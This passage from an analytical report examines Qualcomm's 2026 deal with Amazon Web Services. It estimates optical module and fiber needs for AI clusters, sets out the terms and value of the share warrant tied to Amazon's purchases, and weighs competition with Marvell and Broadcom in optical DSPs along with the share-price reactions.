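| Layers of switches | 1.6T modules between switches only | With 1.6T modules at the switch end of server links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,200 | 37,800 |
| 3 | 50,400 | 63,000 |

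The number of modules therefore ranges from about one for every four chips to five for every eight. Doubling each chip's bandwidth to 400 gigabits per second would double every figure. Halving the capacity between switches would halve the figures in the middle column. At 24 watts each, 50,400 modules would draw 1.2 megawatts, or 12 watts per chip.

Putting NeuronLink on 1.6T modules would change the result far more. Even with only one level of optical links, each chip would need the equivalent of about five modules at its own end and five at the switch, adding about a million modules across the cluster. Trainium4 would need twice as many per chip, which is a strong reason to use smaller or more efficient optics for those links.

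AWS's current clusters probably use more modules than this estimate, but slower ones. According to 智东西, AWS added tens of thousands of AI accelerators and hundreds of thousands of optical components in a typical week of 2026. That is very roughly ten components per accelerator, though the count may include cables, connectors and equipment for ordinary servers. Slower modules would explain part of the difference, since it takes four 400G modules to match the bandwidth of one 1.6T module.

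### The Corning agreement

With three layers of switches, the example cluster has 25,200 links between switches. At 16 parallel fibers per link, these links need about 403,000 fibers, which would total about 40,000 kilometers at an average length of 100 meters. Rodger writes that one campus can contain hundreds of miles of cabling, which is compatible with this estimate because a single cable can hold dozens or hundreds of fibers.

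Amazon's multibillion-dollar agreement with Corning, from June 2026, is larger, but SiliconANGLE gives no fiber length or delivery schedule. Corning sells cables and connectors as well as fiber, so the deal's dollar value can't be converted into kilometers of fiber. Some of the hardware may also go into links between distant data centers, where Futurum describes AWS as wiring a 20-million-kilometer backbone. The agreement shows that Amazon expects to need far more fiber than a few clusters would use, but it gives little indication of how much of that fiber will carry 1.6T links.

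### Where Qualcomm's parts would fit

AWS has not assigned Qualcomm's parts to any of these places. The matches below are inferences from the chips' published speeds and reach.

| Place in the network | Possible Qualcomm chip | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in an UltraServer | CU200 in copper cables for Trainium4 | The announcement covers optical links, and Trainium3 uses PCIe lanes |
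| Server to first switch | O100 in 800G modules | AWS has its own short-reach optics, which may need less signal processing |
| Between switches in a building | O200 in 1.6T modules | AWS needs switches with 200-gigabit lanes to use its full speed |
| RNG | O100 in 400G modules, O200 later | Mostly ordinary cloud traffic |
| Between buildings | O200 up to 2 km, CO400 up to 20 km | Amazon has reportedly lost interest in coherent-lite |

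The O200 is best suited to the links between switches in an AI cluster. These links are usually within its reach, and a switch can fill a 1.6T link by combining traffic from many chips, whereas a Trainium3 server would use only half of the link's capacity.

The O200 would also suit RNG technically. Each lane in an RNG port communicates with a different switch, so the DSP has to follow a separate clock for each lane, which the O200 can do. The O200 can also recover weak signals, which would help with the losses from the many connectors. But a 1.6T module with eight fiber pairs would take up two of the ShuffleBox's four-pair ports, so AWS would have to use more boxes or redesign them.

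## How the share warrant is tied to Amazon's purchases

The warrant rewards Amazon for buying Qualcomm's data-center hardware, though it's unclear whether buying optical parts counts. Qualcomm disclosed the warrant's terms on 8 September in an 8-K, the form US companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The warrant lets an Amazon affiliate buy up to 25 million shares at $161.26 each until 3 September 2036. It carries no voting or other shareholder rights, according to 钛媒体's *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, a Chinese news item that paraphrases the filing. Amazon would get those rights only by exercising the warrant and keeping the shares.

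Amazon can buy shares under the warrant only after they vest. Its initial purchase commitments caused 3.75 million shares, 15 percent of the total, to vest immediately. The other 21.25 million depend on further commercial arrangements, binding orders and purchases. A commercial arrangement might set prices without requiring Amazon to buy anything, whereas a binding order obliges it to pay. The reported terms don't include the size of each step or how many shares depend on each condition.

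Qualcomm did not disclose the dollar value of the initial commitments, according to CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking*. That value cannot be reliably estimated from the 15 percent figure. It would correspond to $9 billion if shares vested in exact proportion to payments of up to $60 billion, but the companies could just as well have agreed to vest a larger portion at the start as a reward for signing.

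### What the $60 billion and $4 billion figures mean

The last shares would vest when Amazon's payments reach $60 billion. Channel Insider's *Amazon Could Acquire $4B Qualcomm Stake Under AWS AI Deal* and CircleID both distinguish the payment milestones from a commitment to spend. Reuters made the spending sound certain by reporting that Amazon received the right to the shares "in exchange for $60 billion in business". Manufacturing Dive mistakenly described $60 billion as the most Amazon is allowed to buy. The reported terms don't prevent Amazon from buying more, but it would earn no further shares.

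The $4 billion figure is what Amazon would pay Qualcomm if it bought all 25 million shares in cash at $161.26 each, a total of $4.03 billion. It is not the value of the supply agreement or of the warrant. The warrant is worth any amount by which the shares' market value exceeds $4.03 billion, plus something for the chance that the shares will rise. Amazon has not invested $4 billion in Qualcomm and may never do so, although The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) called the warrant a "$4B position" and Manufacturing Dive called it a "total investment of $4 billion".

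The terms allow a cashless exercise, in which Qualcomm keeps enough of the shares to cover the exercise price and Amazon receives the rest. If all 25 million shares had vested and Qualcomm traded at $200, the shares would be worth $5 billion and cost $4.03 billion. Amazon could take the difference of about $970 million as 4.8 million shares, without paying cash.

The method also affects how much existing shareholders are diluted. Qualcomm had 1,070 million shares outstanding on 2 November, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). If Amazon paid cash for 25 million new shares, it would own about 2.3 percent of the enlarged company. After a cashless exercise at a share price of $200, it would own less than half a percent.

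### Whether optical parts count

CircleID lists the purchases that count toward the warrant as Qualcomm's "server-chip products, technology, systems and manufacturing services". 钛媒体 lists the same four items in Chinese. Neither list names optics or connectivity, although Qualcomm named optical connectivity in its press release the same day.

The wording allows two readings. If "server-chip" applies to the whole list, optical DSPs are probably outside it, because they go into modules that plug into switches and network cards. If it applies only to "products", "technology" is broad enough to include them. Qualcomm's press release refers to "optical DSP technologies".

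The broader reading is more likely. Qualcomm issued the warrant as part of a collaboration that includes optics, and it had little reason to reward Amazon for buying only one half of what they announced. Still, the list seems to have been written mainly with the custom chips in mind. "Manufacturing services" would suit a project in which AWS designs a chip and Qualcomm gets it made, but it would be an odd term for the sale of a standard DSP.

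How AWS gets the chips could affect vesting as much as the warrant's wording does. Sidley describes the vesting as depending on "actual purchases by Amazon". If module makers buy Qualcomm's DSPs and AWS buys the finished modules, those chips would earn Amazon no shares unless the warrant also counts purchases that other companies make on Amazon's behalf. If it doesn't, AWS has a reason to buy the DSPs itself and have a manufacturer put them into modules.

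Without a published split of the $60 billion, there is no sound way to put a dollar value on the optical part.

### What the warrant is worth to Amazon

Amazon's gain from exercising the whole warrant is the share price minus $161.26, times 25 million. The table shows this gain at four illustrative share prices. It also shows the gain on the 21.25 million shares that had not vested at the start, because only those can still influence what Amazon buys.

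| Share price | Gain on all 25 million shares | As a share of $60 billion | Gain on the 21.25 million unvested shares | As a share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| $200 | $0.97 billion | 1.6% | $0.82 billion | 1.4% |
| $250 | $2.22 billion | 3.7% | $1.89 billion | 3.1% |
| $300 | $3.47 billion | 5.8% | $2.95 billion | 4.9% |

The lowest price is realistic. According to Qualcomm's annual report, the shares held by outside investors were worth $134.0 billion on 27 March 2026, which works out to roughly $125 each. If the price returned to that level and stayed there, Amazon would have no reason to use the warrant.

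If the share price rises by half, from $200 to $300, Amazon's gain more than triples because its cost per share stays the same.

These figures leave out the value of being able to wait. Even if Qualcomm traded at exactly $161.26, Amazon would have up to ten years to see whether the price rose, and could let the warrant expire if it didn't. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing such rights, gives about $60 per share, or $1.5 billion for the whole warrant. This assumes annual share-price volatility of 35 percent, interest rates of 4 percent, and a constant dividend yield based on the 92 cents a share that Qualcomm (2026) paid in the June quarter. The result equals 2.5 percent of $60 billion, and is on the high side because Amazon still has to earn most of the shares.

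Investors seem to have thought the business was worth the cost. The Next Web reported that Qualcomm's shares rose 4 percent on the news. At around the exercise price, Qualcomm's shares are worth about $173 billion in total, so the rise added roughly $7 billion, several times the warrant's estimated value.

### Does it make other suppliers more expensive?

Futurum argues that the warrant makes it more expensive for AWS "at the margin" to buy from Qualcomm's competitors. The table supports this, but the effect is small at a share price of $200. If the unvested shares were spread evenly over $60 billion of purchases, AWS would lose about $1.40 in gains for every $100 it spent elsewhere. A competitor could make up for that by charging about 1.4 percent less. At a share price of $300, it would need to charge almost 5 percent less.

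For an optical chip, differences in power use could easily matter more than the warrant. If a DSP costs $100, an illustrative price, buying it from Qualcomm would bring Amazon $1.40 in warrant gains at a share price of $200, assuming the purchase counts toward the warrant. A competing chip that used one watt less would save 44 kilowatt-hours over five years of continuous use, or about $3.50 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. That saving would exceed the warrant gain at a share price of $200 but not at $300. A difference in failure rates could be worth even more, because the computing time lost to a faulty module can be expensive.

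The vesting steps could make the incentive much stronger at certain times. If the remaining shares vest in ten equal steps, one for every $6 billion Amazon pays, each step is worth about $82 million at a share price of $200. If Amazon were $500 million short of a step just before the warrant expired, moving that much business to Qualcomm would bring a gain equal to 16 percent of the spending. The effect would be weaker earlier in the decade, since Amazon would probably reach the step later anyway.

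The warrant's effect on optical purchases also depends on how many custom chips Amazon buys. If Amazon expects those chips alone to bring its payments to $60 billion, adding optical parts would only make some shares vest sooner. If it expects to fall well short, optical purchases could earn it shares it would not otherwise get.

Amazon's binding orders probably limit its choice of supplier more than the warrant does. Once AWS has to pay for a batch of Qualcomm chips, buying the same quantity elsewhere would mean paying twice. The warrant is more like a volume discount whose size isn't known in advance, because it depends on Qualcomm's share price. AWS's choice of optical supplier can barely influence that price, which still depends heavily on smartphones.

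### Warrants from other chip companies

Amazon had previously received purchase-based warrants from connectivity suppliers, including Credo and Astera Labs, both much smaller than Qualcomm. Reuters reported that such deals are becoming more common across the AI supply chain and that some investors worry about how closely the deals tie chipmakers to their customers.

The closest large comparison is Marvell's agreement with Google, which came a few weeks before Qualcomm's with Amazon. Reuters reported that Google can buy a stake of up to $12.2 billion, and Futurum reported that the warrant vests as Google's purchases rise toward $120 billion. If the $12.2 billion is also the total exercise price, Google can buy about 10 cents' worth of shares for each dollar it spends on Marvell's products, compared with just under 7 cents for Amazon under its deal with Qualcomm. If both suppliers' shares rose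 by the same percentage above their exercise prices, Google would gain about one and a half times as much per dollar of purchases.

Futurum describes AMD's warrant for OpenAI as the precedent for these deals and says it vests against six gigawatts of deployed hardware. That warrant is far more generous than Amazon's. OpenAI's exercise price is one cent per share, so almost the entire value of each share is a gain, while Amazon gains only if Qualcomm's shares rise above $161.26.

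Amazon received the first 3.75 million shares for its opening commitments and has to keep doing business with Qualcomm to earn the rest. The Next Web wrote that Amazon "is being paid in equity to become a customer", which describes the first shares quite well, but the rest work more like a rebate.

### Qualcomm's targets and its November results

Even if Amazon's purchases reach $60 billion, Qualcomm's targets suggest that most of the money would come late in the decade. Qualcomm is aiming for $5 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2027, which began in late September 2026. In June, Qualcomm (2026) set a target of more than $15 billion by fiscal 2029. Spread evenly over ten years, $60 billion would be $6 billion a year from Amazon. That is more than Qualcomm expects from all its data-center customers in fiscal 2027, and 40 percent of the 2029 target.

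Qualcomm expects revenue from connectivity first, then from custom chips, followed by AI accelerators in the second half of fiscal 2027 and a server processor in the second half of fiscal 2028. Futurum reports that at least $1 billion of the fiscal 2027 target should come from two custom-chip customers. If they bring in only that much, Qualcomm would need about $4 billion from everything else. Accelerators would contribute for only half the year, so connectivity would have to supply a large part of the total.

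Qualcomm's regular accounts make this progress hard to follow. Its July results divided $8.5 billion of quarterly chip revenue among handsets, automotive and the internet of things, with no separate line for data centers.

Qualcomm's results on 4 November showed why it wants the new business. Handset chip revenue fell 26 percent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026), and total revenue fell 8 percent to $10.3 billion. ケータイ Watch's *クアルコム、2026年度第4四半期および通期決算を発表* (2026) reported adjusted figures, which leave out certain items, of $10.4 billion in revenue and $2.17 in earnings per share. Revenue for the full fiscal year fell 3 percent to $43.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*.

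Qualcomm kept its $5 billion data-center target for fiscal 2027 and expected revenue from everything except handsets to grow by 60 percent. Its data-center revenue in the September quarter was $650 million, about 6 percent of its total revenue. To reach $5 billion, it needs an average of $1.25 billion a quarter, nearly twice the September amount. It would then have to triple its annual data-center revenue in two years to reach the 2029 target.

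Futurum suggests gauging Amazon's purchases by how quickly its shares vest. The pace could reveal whether the relationship is growing, but purchases of custom inference chips and optical DSPs may count toward the same vesting step, so even a full vesting record might not show how much AWS had spent on optics.

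## How the deal was expected to affect competing suppliers

When Qualcomm and Amazon announced their collaboration, Marvell already had a five-year agreement with AWS that included optical DSPs. The optical part of that agreement is important for judging how much business Qualcomm could win, and from whom, but Futurum and NAND Research, two analyst firms that covered the Qualcomm deal in detail, did not mention it.

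### Who sells what

Data-center connectivity is a chain of separate markets. Qualcomm competes in some of them and could be a supplier in others.

| Product | Established suppliers | Qualcomm's position |
|---|---|---|
| Optical DSPs | Marvell and Broadcom, with MaxLinear and others on a smaller scale | Competitor |
| Optical modules | InnoLight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Possible supplier of DSPs to these companies |
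| Chips for active electrical cables | Credo, Marvell | Competitor, but outside the announced Amazon work |
| Ethernet switch chips | Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia | No switch among its Dragonfly connectivity chips; could license SerDes circuits |
| PCIe retimers, which refresh signals inside and between servers | Astera Labs, Marvell | No retimer among its Dragonfly connectivity chips |

The deal most directly threatens the DSP makers. Module makers buy DSPs, so a third large supplier would give them more bargaining power and another source of chips in a shortage. Module makers would have reason to worry only if AWS began designing its own modules and paid manufacturers just to assemble them.

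Credo is best known for active electrical cables, which the Amazon announcement leaves out, so any immediate threat is to Credo's smaller optical DSP business. Astera Labs is even less exposed because most of its products carry electrical signals over short distances.

Marvell is the largest supplier of optical DSPs, but public figures for its share are scarce because research firms generally sell their vendor rankings to clients. *The Quiet Architect*, from the investment newsletter bepresearch, puts Marvell's share at roughly 70 percent. This is a rough estimate from a weak source, though it fits with Futurum's description of Marvell as dominant in the modules that hyperscalers use. If the estimate is right, Broadcom and all the smaller makers share the remaining 30 percent or so.

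LightCounting's Vladimir Kozlov forecast annual DSP sales of $4 billion for 2028. At that level, every ten percentage points of market share would be worth about $400 million a year. That would be a useful gain for Qualcomm, equal to 8 percent of its data-center revenue target for fiscal 2027. Marvell's much larger custom-chip deal with Google could make it easier for Marvell to absorb a loss of that size.

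The optical market as a whole is much larger than the market for DSPs. TechInsights' *Narrative*, a market report on optical links in AI data centers, describes an "$84B race" between 2025 and 2030. Even if that is the total for all six years, it averages $14 billion a year, more than three times Kozlov's figure for DSPs. Most of the money goes to makers of modules, lasers and other parts, and Qualcomm has little to sell in those categories. TechInsights also expects the industry to move quickly from 400G and 800G to 1.6T and 3.2T.

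AWS's own purchases could be a substantial part of the DSP market. If 200,000 of the optical components that AWS installed in a typical week of 2026 were modules, each with a $100 DSP, its purchases would support about $1 billion of DSP sales a year. A supplier with a fifth of those sales would receive about $200 million. The module count and the DSP price are guesses, but the result suggests that Qualcomm could win a valuable position at AWS without taking a large part of Marvell's total revenue.

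### The rival chips

| Chip | Company | Signaling | Data rate | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O200 | Qualcomm | PAM4, 200G per lane | 1.6T | 3 nm |
| Ara | Marvell | PAM4, 200G per lane | 1.6T | 3 nm |
| Taurus | Broadcom | PAM4, 400G per optical lane | 1.6T | 3 nm |
| CO400 | Qualcomm | Coherent-lite | 800G | 5 nm |
| Aquila | Marvell | Coherent-lite | 1.6T | Not given |

Marvell's Ara is the closest match for the O200, with the same data rate, lane speed and generation of manufacturing technology. bepresearch says Ara cuts module power by more than 20 percent, but Qualcomm has published no power figure for the O200, so their efficiency can't be compared. Ara's clearest advantage is that it came first, as Qualcomm expected to start producing its 1.6T generation only by the end of 2026.

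Marvell has also added chips to its 1.6T range since Ara. Converge Digest reported that Marvell would send customers samples of the new chips in the first quarter of 2026. In the announcement, Marvell promoted its "manufacturing capacity" alongside performance and power efficiency. Capacity could matter as much as any technical difference. If Qualcomm's supply problems extend to its DSPs, AWS may have to buy from Marvell even where it would prefer Qualcomm.

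Broadcom's Taurus DSP, introduced in March, has 400-gigabit optical lanes, which puts it a generation ahead of the O200 in lane speed. But a Taurus module can't exchange data with an O200 module, because it uses four of these lanes rather than eight 200-gigabit lanes. AWS would have to use the same kind of module at both ends of a link. Taurus could therefore compete for new links, but it couldn't serve as a replacement part in links that already use 200-gigabit lanes.

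Ara and the O200 are much easier to interchange, as long as both ends use the same error correction. This gives AWS a practical reason to approve both. If one company's chips run short or prove faulty, AWS can install modules that use the other's without redesigning the network.

The Futurum analyst Brendan Burke argued in *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (2026) that Taurus gave Broadcom a lead of perhaps six months or more. Broadcom was already providing samples in March, while Marvell planned to sample two new chips, Electra and Libra, in the second half of the year. But Electra and Libra are coherent DSPs, which mainly serve longer links. Marvell's new PAM4 chips compete more directly with Taurus for links inside buildings. They were due to sample at about the same time as Broadcom's, and Broadcom's lead over them was in 400-gigabit lanes rather than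 timing.

That lead could still hurt Qualcomm later. Module makers that learn to build with Taurus now will have experience with the lanes that 3.2T modules need, so Burke expects the winner of a 1.6T design to have an advantage at 3.2T. Qualcomm's roadmap has no 3.2T products until 2028.

The CO400's main rival for links between buildings is Aquila, which Counterpoint Research describes as the first coherent-lite chip for the O-band, with a range of 2 to 20 kilometers. The CO400 works in the same band and has the same maximum reach, but half the data rate. Their rivalry probably matters little to the Amazon deal, because Amazon has reportedly moved on from coherent-lite for its campuses.

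Marvell also sells coherent DSPs for distances that the CO400 can't cover. Cignal AI (2026) reported in April that Marvell and Cisco's Acacia dominated the market for coherent DSPs at 400G. It expects much more competition at 800G, where it forecasts shipments of more than 200,000 ports in 2026, and 1.6T versions are due in 2027. A move to a faster generation can therefore open a market dominated by two companies to new competitors, because every supplier has to offer a new chip and every buyer has to test one. The same could happen with PAM4 at 1.6T, which would help Qualcomm. However, the new competitors in coherent optics include large network-equipment companies that can use their own chips, while Qualcomm has to sell its DSPs to others.

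### What observers predicted

Burke, analyzing the Amazon deal for Futurum, called optics both the nearest source of revenue and the "hardest competitive ground". Burke wrote that Marvell owns the dominant DSP business and that Broadcom supplies switch chips and DSPs to most AI networks. To compete with them, Qualcomm can offer SerDes circuits, optical DSPs and custom processors from one engineering organization. Burke left open whether AWS would use Qualcomm as a second source or as its main supplier for some modules, and expected the answer to appear in module makers' supply chains before Qualcomm's reports.

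The judgment about competition is well founded. The judgment about revenue holds for Qualcomm's connectivity business as a whole, which was already selling 800G chips. It is less certain for revenue from Amazon, whose optical purchases could well come later than its first custom inference chips.

CircleID saw potential for more competition "across the data-center compute and connectivity supply chain". More competition is almost certain when another supplier enters the market with a large customer, but CircleID did not identify which companies would lose sales or have to lower their prices.

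Duprey (2026), who writes about stocks for 24/7 Wall St., made a bolder forecast in *Amazon Just Handed Qualcomm a Slice of AWS's AI Buildout*. Duprey interpreted the deal as AWS adding a second supplier and as a sign that hyperscalers are weakening the established chip companies. The main example was Broadcom, which projects roughly $115 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2027.

The size of the deal gives Broadcom little reason for alarm. If Amazon reached the $60 billion ceiling, the average of $6 billion a year would equal about 5 percent of the AI revenue Broadcom projects for fiscal 2027. Without the deal, much of that money would have gone to other companies or to no outside supplier. AWS's Trainium program, Marvell and Nvidia are at least as relevant to the inference chips as Broadcom is, and Marvell has more to lose than Broadcom in optical DSPs.

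NAND Research was more optimistic about the incumbents, describing Qualcomm as competing for a "distinct, additional slice" of AWS's spending, separate from Marvell's work on Trainium. This is plausible for the inference chips, which may do work that Trainium does less efficiently. It is harder to apply to optics, because a switch port takes one module and a module normally contains one supplier's DSP. When AWS fills a port with a Qualcomm-based module, Marvell and Broadcom can't sell a DSP for that port. The optical spending is additional only in that AWS keeps adding ports.

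Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026) presented Qualcomm as a rival to the AI-chip companies AMD and Nvidia. That may be the right comparison for Qualcomm's data-center business overall, but it omits the two companies that Qualcomm most needs to displace in optics.

Some reactions were less enthusiastic. The German financial news site FinanzNachrichten.de headlined its story, *Qualcomm* (2026), with analysts' warnings about hype without numbers. The warning applies especially to the optical part of the deal, because Qualcomm gave no volume or price for it.

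Analyst firms often have business relationships with the companies they assess. Futurum and NAND Research both disclose that they do or have done paid work for technology companies, possibly including those in their articles. Futurum also discloses that AI tools helped produce its article. Kozlov's forecast appeared on Alphawave's product page, and he called Marvell's DSPs "essential to many high-speed links" in Marvell's announcement. His work with rival companies makes him somewhat less likely to favor one of them. These ties don't make the forecasts wrong, but all of these firms benefit when clients see the market as large and important.

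### Marvell's earlier agreement with AWS

NAND Research wrote that Qualcomm's strongest distinction was its pairing of custom processors with connectivity, which none of Marvell, Broadcom or MediaTek offers "as a single integrated deal with the same hyperscaler".

Marvell had announced such a deal almost two years earlier. On 2 December 2024, Marvell (2024) said that its five-year agreement with AWS covered:

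- custom AI products
- optical DSPs
- DSPs for active electrical cables
- PCIe retimers
- optical modules for links between data centers
- Ethernet switch chips

This list includes both halves of Qualcomm's deal and four other kinds of product. Under the agreement, Marvell would in turn use AWS's cloud to design chips. Qualcomm likewise plans to do more of its chip design on AWS.

Qualcomm announced the optical work as an addition to the custom inference chips and gave no sign that it would design the two to work together. A joint design might justify NAND Research's claim by making Qualcomm's offering "integrated" in a way that Marvell's sale of several products to AWS under one contract is not. Qualcomm could use its SerDes circuits in both the chips and the optical links, but Marvell could also share its own SerDes circuits across its products.

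Another defense would be that Marvell no longer designs custom AI chips for AWS, but NAND Research can't easily use it, because its own comparison describes Marvell as a partner inside AWS's Trainium and Inferentia programs. Cody Acree, an analyst at the investment bank Benchmark, downgraded Marvell's stock in December 2025 because he believed Amazon had given the Trainium3 and Trainium4 designs to Alchip, a Taiwanese company. *Marvell stock falls on Microsoft-Broadcom talks and Amazon design loss fears* (2025) quotes him as having "a high degree of conviction" about this.

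The claim is more convincing for MediaTek because, according to NAND Research, its custom-chip work for Google has no equivalent optical part. It is less clear for Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips and also sells switch chips and DSPs, but this doesn't establish that Google buys them all under one agreement. NAND Research also described AWS as Qualcomm's first Western hyperscaler customer for data-center chips, although the same article lists Meta as a customer Qualcomm named in June.

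If Marvell's five-year agreement with AWS began when it was announced, it runs until about December 2029 and will overlap with Qualcomm's first 1.6T generation and at least the start of its 3.2T generation. Neither Marvell nor Qualcomm has said that its agreement is exclusive or published the number of optical DSPs that AWS must buy. AWS can probably keep both suppliers and shift orders between them.

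A broad agreement gives a supplier such as Qualcomm a good chance to compete for each new design, but Acree's claim, if correct, also suggests that it doesn't guarantee a win. Marvell's agreement with AWS was "multi-generational" and included custom AI products, yet Amazon would have moved two generations of its most important chip elsewhere within about a year.

### Second source or main supplier?

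Qualcomm is most likely to begin as a second source for AWS, an additional approved supplier of a part that AWS already gets from another company. Marvell's contract is the strongest evidence for this. AWS also generally uses several sources for computing and networking. Futurum's list of them includes AWS's own chip designers, Marvell, Broadcom, Nvidia and the AI-chip company Cerebras.

A second supplier can reduce an incumbent's revenue even if it sells little, because the buyer can use it to negotiate lower prices. For example, if Marvell supplied all of AWS's optical DSPs, AWS could move 20 percent of its orders to Qualcomm and threaten to move more unless Marvell cut its price by 10 percent. If Marvell agreed, its revenue from selling these chips to AWS would fall by 28 percent, with 20 points from the lost orders and 8 from the lower price.

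Marvell could report strong growth at AWS even if Qualcomm took a considerable share, so Marvell's total sales are a poor test of whether the deal has hurt it. According to Duprey, Amazon is on course to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027. If AWS's purchases of DSPs doubled too, Marvell's revenue from them would still rise by 44 percent after it lost the orders and cut its price, though it would have doubled without Qualcomm.

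The same growth helps explain why AWS would want another supplier. Amazon's capital spending was $53.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Duprey reports that it has already reserved most of its 2027 capacity and is signing for 2028. A shortage of a cheap chip could leave expensive accelerators idle. The $6 billion a year that Amazon might pay Qualcomm in total would be less than 3 percent of its capital spending at the annualized second-quarter rate. The optics alone would cost less, and that would be a reasonable price for protection against shortages if the parts work.

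Lengthy testing favors companies that AWS has already approved. Burke notes that module makers are reluctant to redesign a product once they have validated its DSP, so a supplier whose chip is chosen tends to keep the business. A faulty DSP can be expensive to find and replace, so a buyer has good reason to test at length before ordering in volume. For modules that already use Marvell or Broadcom DSPs, a slightly cheaper or more efficient Qualcomm chip probably won't justify redesigning and retesting the module.

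This obstacle is smaller when network speeds change. Moving from 800G to 1.6T requires new modules, so module makers have to choose and test new DSPs anyway. Burke identifies 2027 and 2028 as the critical years for large-scale use of 1.6T modules. If Qualcomm starts production on schedule, it will be late but still in time to compete. Tony Pialis told investors in June that a hyperscaler had already approved Qualcomm's connectivity products. If that hyperscaler was AWS, Qualcomm also has a head start. If it was another company, AWS's own testing may have begun later.

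Futurum points out that Qualcomm's 1.6T optical capability has not yet been independently validated. In March, Burke wrote that Broadcom's and Marvell's claims about power also needed independent tests. The incumbents' advantage comes mainly from their record with large customers rather than from public tests. AWS can test the chip itself and need not publish the results. A volume order would be good evidence that the chip had passed, but outsiders might not learn of it until a module maker named its DSP supplier.

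### Competing with its own customers

Futurum also objects that Qualcomm wants to design custom chips for hyperscalers while selling AI accelerators that compete with the chips those companies design for themselves. Broadcom and Marvell deliberately avoid that conflict. AWS might hesitate to share its plans with Qualcomm or to depend on a company that would profit if Amazon's Trainium chips did badly.

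Sharing information with a supplier is a more serious concern for inference chips than for optics. To design a custom processor, Qualcomm may need to know how AWS's models use memory and what AWS expects to need several years ahead. An optical DSP carries data the same way whichever model produced it. Its supplier still learns about volumes, dates and link speeds, and could use them to estimate the size of future clusters, but it learns much less about how AWS's accelerators work.

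AWS already buys large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, although they compete with its own Trainium chips. Microsoft and Meta have also announced data-center work with Qualcomm. These cases suggest that hyperscalers tolerate a supplier's competing products when the supplier has something they need. AWS has less reason to do so for Qualcomm's DSP, because it can get one from two other companies.

Nvidia could also affect the DSP market by making its own chips. In March, Burke cited reports that Nvidia was developing 1.6T DSPs and expected them to meet about half of its internal networking demand. Marvell and Broadcom would then sell less to Nvidia and have spare capacity just as Qualcomm entered the market, giving them more reason to compete for AWS's orders, perhaps by cutting prices.

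### Share prices around the announcement

Investors' initial enthusiasm for Qualcomm after the deal partly faded. The shares rose more than 9 percent before the market opened (wallstreetONLINE, *Qualcomm-Aktie*, 2026). On 8 September they reached $183.49 but last traded at $174.09, up 3.2 percent (Edgeman, *Qualcomm (NASDAQ:QCOM) Shares Up 3.2%*, 2026). These figures imply a previous close of about $168.70, which means the shares lost almost two-thirds of the gain they had made at the day's high.

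The connectivity suppliers' shares had been moving sharply before the announcement. On 4 September, the last trading day before it, Astera Labs rose 9.8 percent and Marvell 7.1 percent, while Nvidia rose 0.8 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia Barely Moved. These 2 AI Connectivity Stocks Jumped More Than 7%*. A week earlier, Marvell had dropped more than 8 percent in early trading after reporting results that GDN Online called solid. Investors wanted to know how quickly the Google deal would bring in revenue. With swings this large, a move of a few percent on the day of the Qualcomm announcement would be weak evidence about optical competition.

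Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, appeared on CNBC that day to discuss the company's previous six months and an upcoming investor day, according to Marvell's *Matt Murphy on CNBC’s Mad Money with Jim Cramer September 8, 2026* (2026).

Over a longer period, Marvell's shareholders showed little sign of fear. The share price rose 27.5 percent, from $206.48 on 2 September (Johansen 2026, *Marvell Technology (NASDAQ:MRVL) Shares Down 1.9% After Insider Selling*) to $263.27 on 29 September (Garza 2026, *Marvell Technology (NASDAQ:MRVL) Shares Climb 4.5%*). Part of that rise came before the Qualcomm deal. If the price barely changed on 3 September, it was about $221 at the close on 4 September and rose another 19 percent in the roughly three weeks after the announcement.

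Investors clearly didn't see the Amazon deal as a reason to abandon Marvell. They may still have expected Marvell to lose some DSP sales to Qualcomm, but to gain much more from its Google deal or from demand for AI hardware in general.

### What has happened since

Marvell's shares then fell by about half. On 5 November, Moadel (2026) linked the fall to an all-stock acquisition and an election-night shock to AI spending in *Marvell Just Dropped 49% in a Month*. Two weeks later, in *Marvell Just Plummeted 49% in a Month as Tech-Sector Collateral Damage Continues*, Moadel (2026) said the pending deal was with the laser maker Lumentum, and also cited a wider fall in technology shares and rumors about Google's chips. Neither explanation involved Qualcomm. Moadel also said Marvell's business was still growing very quickly.

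Marvell's Lumentum deal could change the optical market more than Qualcomm's entry does. If the deal closes, Marvell will make both the DSPs and the lasers for optical modules, and could design them to work together and sell them as a package. That would be a stronger bundle for optical links than Qualcomm's mix of DSPs and custom processors, because module makers need a laser for every module and have no use for inference chips.

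The deal would also give Marvell a neutrality problem like Qualcomm's. Burke counts Lumentum as a module manufacturer, so Marvell would own a competitor of other module makers that buy its DSPs. Some of them might want to buy more chips from suppliers that don't sell finished modules, which could include Qualcomm. But Lumentum was one of Qualcomm's partners in the September demonstration of an optical link between chips, and that partnership may be harder to continue under Marvell's ownership.

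Demand for optical parts has stayed strong elsewhere in the supply chain. A summary of Coherent's results, published on Futurum's site on 6 November, noted higher laser output and growing demand for links between AI data centers. This supports the expectation that the market can take another DSP supplier without shrinking the incumbents' business. But the summary doesn't show who supplies the DSPs, and links between data centers mostly need equipment with a longer reach than the O200.

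If the unnamed hyperscaler in Qualcomm's November optical-chip deal is not Amazon, Marvell and Broadcom face a new competitor at two of their largest potential buyers. Losing some orders to Qualcomm at both would suggest that its chips can compete beyond AWS, whereas losing them only at AWS might reflect Amazon's preference for several suppliers. The announcement gave no figures to show how much business was involved.
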